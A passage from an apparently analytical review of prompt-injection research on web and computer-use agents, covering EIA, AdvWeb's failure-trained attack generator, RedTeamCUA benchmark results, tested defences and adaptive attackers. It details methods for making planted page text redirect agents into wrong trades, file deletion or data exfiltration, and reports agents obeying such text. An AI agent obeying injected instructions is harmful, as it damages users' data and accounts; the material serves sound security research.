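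Liao and colleagues rejected page control in RedTeamCUA because websites have access controls and design standards that keep outsiders from changing their pages. Other researchers have raised similar doubts. Wang and colleagues, who also assume page control, admit that it may not apply to highly trusted sites such as Amazon. *AdInject* (2025) describes an attack delivered through online ads, which any advertiser can buy, and reports success rates often above 60%. According to *MobileProbe* (2026), outsiders mostly cannot insert invisible HTML into Android apps.

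*MobileProbe* credits Liao and colleagues with the first systematic study of environmental injection against web agents. Researchers now use the term for a whole class of attacks, including some that don't share the original assumptions. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025), for example, the attacker only uploads an image or a short text to a website. The paper criticises many earlier methods for neglecting how live pages change around the planted content.

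### AdvWeb: learning from the agent's mistakes

EIA changes only the field in which the agent enters a value. AdvWeb, which Chejian Xu led, instead changes the value entered in the original field. In its main example, a user asks for Microsoft shares and the agent orders NVIDIA shares.

The attackers in EIA and AdvWeb have the same control over the page, and neither sees the model's weights. EIA uses a fixed line of text and needs no contact with the agent beforehand. AdvWeb's attacker has to test texts on the agent first, and must know which field the agent will use next, because the text goes there.

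Xu and colleagues began by having GPT-4 write 10 misleading texts for each of 240 training tasks. They ran SeeAct on the altered pages and sorted the texts into those that worked and those that didn't. They then trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, to write such texts itself. It first learned to imitate the successful ones, much as AmpleGCG learned from successful suffixes. Xu and colleagues then used the failures as well, with a method called direct preference optimisation. For a page $h$, a successful text $q^+$ and a failed text $q^-$, it minimises

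$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(q^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q^+ \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(q^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q^- \mid h)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the end of the imitation stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the generator can move from the copy. The loss falls as the generator becomes more likely than the copy to write the successful text and less likely than the copy to write the failed one.

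Imitation alone gave a 69.5% success rate against the GPT-4V agent, and learning from failures raised it to 97.5%. Comparing successes with failures seems to matter because tiny differences in the text decide the outcome. In one pair of texts, changing a single pronoun turned a failure into a success.

The tests covered 200 further Mind2Web tasks in finance, medicine, housing and cooking. (The paper's figure of 440 tasks includes the training set.) The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against an agent running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The best competing method, in which GPT-4 wrote the texts without learning from the agent's responses, reached 64% on GPT-4V and 28% on Gemini. GCG, which Xu and colleagues ran on an open model before transferring the results to the two agents, scored zero on both.

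Xu and colleagues call the attack "controllable" because the attacker can change its target without further training. The generated text contains a placeholder for the target value, so the attacker can replace "NVIDIA" with "Apple" and leave the rest unchanged. When they swapped new targets into attacks that had worked on the GPT-4V agent, 98.5% still worked.

Other changes weakened the attack more. Moving the text from after the target field to before it cut the success rate to 71% overall and 26% in finance. Texts that worked on GPT-4V succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini, so the attacker needs to train against the model the victim uses. The attack is black-box, but collecting the training data takes about 2,400 trial runs.

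Xu and colleagues tried three defences on the Gemini agent: marking off the user's request with random characters, warning the agent about injections, and repeating the request after the input. With each defence, the attack's average success rate was still 89 or 90%. It fell to between 57% and 66% in finance but stayed above 93% in the other three areas. These defences only change the wording of the agent's input, so the result is weak evidence about stronger measures, such as checking the typed value against the user's request. In the share example, that check would reveal that the user never mentioned NVIDIA.

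EIA failed to steal the full request, but AdvWeb almost always changed what the agent typed. The difference is a little puzzling because both attacks used invisible text on SeeAct, and the planning stage saw a normal page in both cases. The most likely explanation is that the grounding stage outputs the value as well as the box, and can depart from the plan if the hidden text is persuasive enough. EIA used a fixed text for the full request, whereas AdvWeb's generator had learned from thousands of trials. Replacing one company's name with another is also a smaller departure from the plan than typing out the whole request. If this explanation is right, SeeAct's separate planning stage gives less protection than EIA's 0% success rate suggests.

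The objection about page control applies here too. Someone who can rewrite a trading page could alter the order as the page sends it, without misleading the agent. Liao and colleagues had suggested that misleading an agent into buying the wrong item went beyond what ordinary web attacks could do.

### What saved pages cannot show

A saved page does not respond to the agent. In the EIA paper's main example, the agent types the recipient's name into the planted box and moves on to the email address, leaving the real name box empty. Liao and colleagues found that the agent's next step was still nearly always correct, and concluded that the attack hardly disturbs its work. A live website would probably reject the form because the name is missing. The agent might then fill in the real box and finish the task, or it might get stuck and alert the user.

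Tests on saved pages also count only the recorded route as correct. When Zheng and colleagues ran SeeAct on 90 tasks, it completed 3.3% on saved pages and 37.8% on live websites, where they accepted any route that worked. An agent choosing its own route might never reach a tampered field, or might reach several. The attack success rates for single steps could therefore be too high or too low for a whole task, and both attack papers call for tests on live, interactive sites.

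Later work suggests that agents can take a wrong step far more often than the attack succeeds. In *ANGLER* (2026), which scores attacks at the end of the task, agents engaged with malicious pop-ups 52% of the time, but the attacker achieved the goal in only 17% of cases. The choice of model matters even more. GPT-4o engaged with the pop-ups 83% of the time, while newer models rarely did. Across four kinds of attack through the page's design, Claude Sonnet 5.5's highest engagement rate was 2.3% and GPT-6.1 Sol's was 5.4%. Attacks that *ANGLER* classes as direct prompt injection still succeeded against both models about a third of the time.

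## Tests on a full computer: RedTeamCUA and later retests

RedTeamCUA uses a working computer instead of saved pages, so an attack can run to completion. Liao and colleagues run Ubuntu, a version of Linux, on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can reset after each test. Its browser connects to private copies of three services: a forum like Reddit, a chat service like Slack and a file store like Google Drive. The agent can delete files or send private data to a stranger without causing damage outside the simulation. The virtual machine came from OSWorld, an existing test environment that lets its browser reach the live internet, and the websites came from two others, WebArena and TheAgentCompany.

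The attacker can only post text where ordinary users can, but the harm can be greater than in EIA because the agent controls the whole machine. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to install a software package by following a forum post, and the attacker plants a comment that presents a harmful step as required for the installation.

Other assumptions favour the attacker. The attacker never sees the user's request, but the planted text always fits it. The files it names always exist on the machine, and the agents know the administrator password. Liao and colleagues reply that some of these files are on every Linux system, and that even one correct guess about a private file could do lasting damage. The results therefore show how agents respond to a well-aimed attack, but not how often they would encounter one.

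### The benchmark

The test set, RTC-Bench, pairs each of nine user goals with each of 24 attacker goals. The user wants to install software, change a setting or set up a project. Five of the attacker's goals concern confidentiality (sending files to an outsider), 14 concern integrity (deleting, altering or locking files) and five concern availability (stopping services or using up the machine's resources). Each pair has four variants because the user's request can be general or specific and the planted text can use ordinary language or code. That makes 9 × 24 × 4 = 864 cases, although the published percentages imply that the main results cover about 834.

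In the main tests, the agent starts on the page with the planted text and has ten steps. Liao and colleagues chose this starting point because GPT-4o often failed to find the page in early trials, and failing to reach the page doesn't show that an agent can resist the attack. GPT-4o also read the agent's output from each of the three runs to judge whether the agent had attempted the harmful action.

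| Agent | Attempted | Succeeded at least once in three runs | Succeeded in all three | Average for a single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% | 42.3% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 41.4% | 21.2% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.0% | 39.3% | 18.1% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% | 21.6% | 32% |
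| Operator, every check approved | 47.8% | 30.9% | 6.0% | 18% |
| Operator, with its checks | 14.1% | 7.6% | 0.1% | 3% |

The paper's headline figures are those for at least one success in three runs. The last column follows from the published rates for at least one, at least two and all three successes, which add up to the expected number of successes per case. For GPT-4o, this gives

$$\frac{66.2 + 54.3 + 42.3}{3} \approx 54\%$$

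The single-run average matters most for Operator, whose rate falls from 7.6% to about 3%. The higher figure is still relevant because an attacker whose comment stays on a popular page gets many attempts.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of harm. GPT-4o tried to send out private data in 87% of the confidentiality cases but succeeded in only 10%. It succeeded in 92% of the integrity cases, many of which need only one command. Since integrity cases make up more than half of the benchmark, the overall rate is weighted towards the harms that are easiest to carry out.

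Attacks worked best in the chat service. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents trust direct messages more than forum comments, and that sending a file seems more natural in a chat. The task wording may also matter. In the chat cases, the user tells the agent to ask a named IT specialist and act on the answer, which gives the agent a good reason to trust what it reads.

The user's instructions affected how often attacks succeeded. When requests were specific rather than general, the success rate against Operator with every check approved fell from 41% to 21%, though the rate against GPT-4o hardly changed. When the user asked the agent only to report the instructions it read, not follow them, the rate was zero for both computer-use versions of Claude and 37% for GPT-4o. An agent that never acts on what it reads is much safer, but the user then has to carry out the steps.

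### What Operator's checks contribute

Operator asks the user to confirm critical actions and shows a warning when it detects a possible injection. Liao and colleagues count an attack as blocked if a warning appears at any point, or if Operator asks for confirmation while pursuing the attacker's goal. The 7.6% figure therefore applies if the user always stops the agent at that moment, and the 30.9% figure applies if the user approves everything. The rate with a real user would probably fall between the two.

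When Liao and colleagues ran 50 high-risk cases from start to finish, warnings stopped 30 attacks, requests for confirmation stopped three, and five attacks succeeded. A warning about a suspected injection also tells an inattentive user more than a routine request to enter an email address, the kind of request that made supervision difficult in EIA. Even when every check was approved, attacks on Operator succeeded less than half as often as attacks on GPT-4o, so the checks aren't its only advantage.

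### Running the whole task

In those 50 cases, the agent started from the beginning of the task, had to find the page itself and had up to 50 steps. Attacks succeeded in 50% of cases against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 48% against Claude Opus 4 and 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate was 83% against Claude Opus 4.5, or 38 of 46 cases. It would be 76% if all four missing cases were failures. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 25 of the 50 cases. In the other 25, the model recognised the injection in its reasoning and continued with the user's task.

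The 83% isn't comparable with Operator's 7.6% or GPT-4o's 66.2%, because Liao and colleagues chose the 50 cases that had the highest success rates in the main tests. When every check was approved, attacks on Operator succeeded 30.9% of the time on the full benchmark, but 94% of the time on these 50 cases under the same starting conditions. The rate on the 50 fell to 42% when Operator had to run the whole task. The 83% shows that a recent agent could carry many of the most effective attacks through to the end, but it isn't an estimate of Opus 4.5's rate on all 864 cases.

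### Four added defences

Liao and colleagues used the same 50 cases to test four defences beyond those built into the commercial agents. Two of them try to detect planted text before the agent acts on it. LlamaFirewall, which uses a small text classifier, detected none of the injections. PromptArmor uses a larger language model, and its best version caught 30%. With GPT-4.1, PromptArmor caught 28% when given a text description of the screen but only 2% when given a screenshot.

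These are poor results, given that all the attacks follow one obvious template. Detection is also difficult here because legitimate setup guides contain many commands, and whether a command is harmful can depend on what the user wanted.

The third defence was a warning in the agent's instructions to watch for injections and keep to the user's goal. It cut attack success nearly in half, to around 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Operator with every check approved. A similar warning had barely helped against EIA. One likely reason is that the planted text in RedTeamCUA is visible, so the agent can notice that it asks for something the user didn't mention.

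The fourth was Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to give trusted instructions priority over outside text. It attempted the attacker's goal in 52% of cases and achieved it in 32%, while completing only 68% of the users' tasks. Some of the gap between attempts and successes comes from the model's limited skill. Liao and colleagues give no result for the same model without this training, so the benefit of the training is unclear.

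### Are more capable agents more vulnerable?

Liao and colleagues argue that agents will become more dangerous as they become more capable, unless defences improve too. The AmpleGCG and EIA results had hinted at something similar, but GPT-4's resistance to the suffixes counted against it, and EIA's smallest model was too weak for its low attack success rate to indicate caution.

The whole-task tests make it possible to separate ability from obedience. An attack succeeds only if the agent reaches the planted text, obeys it and finishes the harmful action, so

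$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{obey} \mid \text{reach}) \times P(\text{finish} \mid \text{obey})$$

Liao and colleagues inspected every run by hand and sorted the outcomes, from which these rates follow:

| Agent | Reached the planted text | Obeyed after reaching it | Finished after obeying | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 70% | 91% | 78% | 50% |
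| Claude Opus 4 | 78% | 77% | 80% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Operator, every check approved | 78% | 59% | 91% | 42% |

(The table omits Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stopped abruptly in ten cases for no clear reason.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 obeyed the injected instructions at almost the same rate, but the attacks succeeded far more often against Opus 4.5 because it was better at finding the page and finishing what it started. Opus 4.6 was at least as capable as Opus 4.5 but obeyed only half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 both score 50% in the table, but for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often tried to carry out the attack and failed, whereas Opus 4.6 failed to carry it out only when it had spotted the attack.

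The comparison is a little unfair to Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it includes only cases in which that model had already fallen for the attack at least once. But the full benchmark shows the same pattern. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the attacker's goal less often than its predecessor (64% of cases compared with 74%) but achieved it more often (43% compared with 31%).

So a more capable agent is more dangerous when it follows an injected instruction, but it isn't more likely to follow one. Later tests also show no steady link between capability and attack success. In *INFUSE* (2026), which tests injections across a range of agent tasks, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5-Nano almost never refused, so its low rate may be due more to missing the injected instructions or carrying them out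 badly than to caution.

### An attacker that learns from failure

RTC-Bench attacks every agent with the same fixed template. Developers can train an agent to spot that template, but the agent may still fall for other wording. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 50 forum cases drawn at random from the benchmark. Their attacker, the language model Grok-4.3, writes a new text for each case and gets up to ten tries. After a failure, another call to the model examines what the agent did and adds general lessons to a shared library, which the attacker uses in later cases.

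| Agent | Fixed text from RedTeamCUA | New texts, no learning | New texts, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

An attacker who learned from Gemini 3.5 Flash's refusals succeeded in 28% of cases, though the model would have seemed immune if tested with only the fixed text. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 42%, so the ranking of Gemini and Opus 4.8 means little. The improvement over the fixed text is still much larger than chance would explain.

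Some of the increase may come from the extra tries. An agent can respond differently to the same text, although Xiong and colleagues argue that repeating a fixed text only reproduces the same attack. In RedTeamCUA, repeating the same attack three times raised success against Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about 32% to 43%. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because both attackers had ten tries, and learning still added 14 to 20 points.

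In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues avoided the problem of repeated tries by freezing the library and giving the attacker one try at each of 50 new cases, built around a user task it had not seen before. The attacker succeeded in 48% of cases against Opus 4.6, 20% against Opus 4.8 and 26% against Gemini, compared with 28%, 12% and 6% without the library. The lessons carried over to a new task, although the planted text was still a comment on the same forum.

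This attacker needs more information than the one in RedTeamCUA. It sees the agent's screen and actions, any reasoning the provider returns, and whether each attack worked. An attacker could get most of this by running the same commercial agent on a private machine, then use what they learned to attack other users.

The 16% for Opus 4.6 is lower than the 50% that Liao and colleagues reported for the same model and nearly the same template, mainly because the two groups chose different cases. Liao and colleagues used the 50 most successful attacks from all three services, while Xiong and colleagues drew cases at random from the forum, where attacks tend to work less well than in chat. Xiong and colleagues' sample also covers only two of the nine user goals. They count an attack as successful only if the agent also completes the user's task, but this rule can't explain much of the difference,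 because agents that carried out the attack nearly always finished that task.

### Newer agents

Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.6 against both the fixed and the adaptive attacker. Developers have since reported further progress. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks succeeded in the 129 scenarios Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 tries, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

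These success rates depend heavily on the test. Against Opus 4.5, 83% of the selected RedTeamCUA attacks succeeded, but in Anthropic's own browser test, an adaptive attacker succeeded with 8.0% of its attacks, or 1.4% with the company's extra safeguards on. One reason for the gap is that the RedTeamCUA attacks were selected. Another is that Anthropic counted each attack separately and allowed the attacker 100 per environment, so one success among many failures hardly raises the rate.

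Other results for these models show that attacks succeed much more often with repeated tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan attack success rates of 4.7% for one try, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would reach 38% after ten and 99% after 100, so some cases must be much harder than others, as with the jailbreak suffixes. For Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8% for one try and 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards. The same model resisted all 200 tries in a restricted coding environment, so how easily an agent is misled can depend on the setting.

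Attack success also depends on the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested recent models on AgentDojo, where agents use software tools such as email but don't operate a whole computer. Attacks with a fixed goal succeeded in at most 2.3% of cases within three tries against GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. When the attacker aimed for a wrong result close to what the user had asked for, the rates rose to 32.4%, 10.9% and 7.5% respectively. This resembles AdvWeb's swap of one company's shares for another's. A slightly wrong version of the user's task is much harder for an agent to notice than a comment telling it to delete a system folder, which it may learn to distrust.
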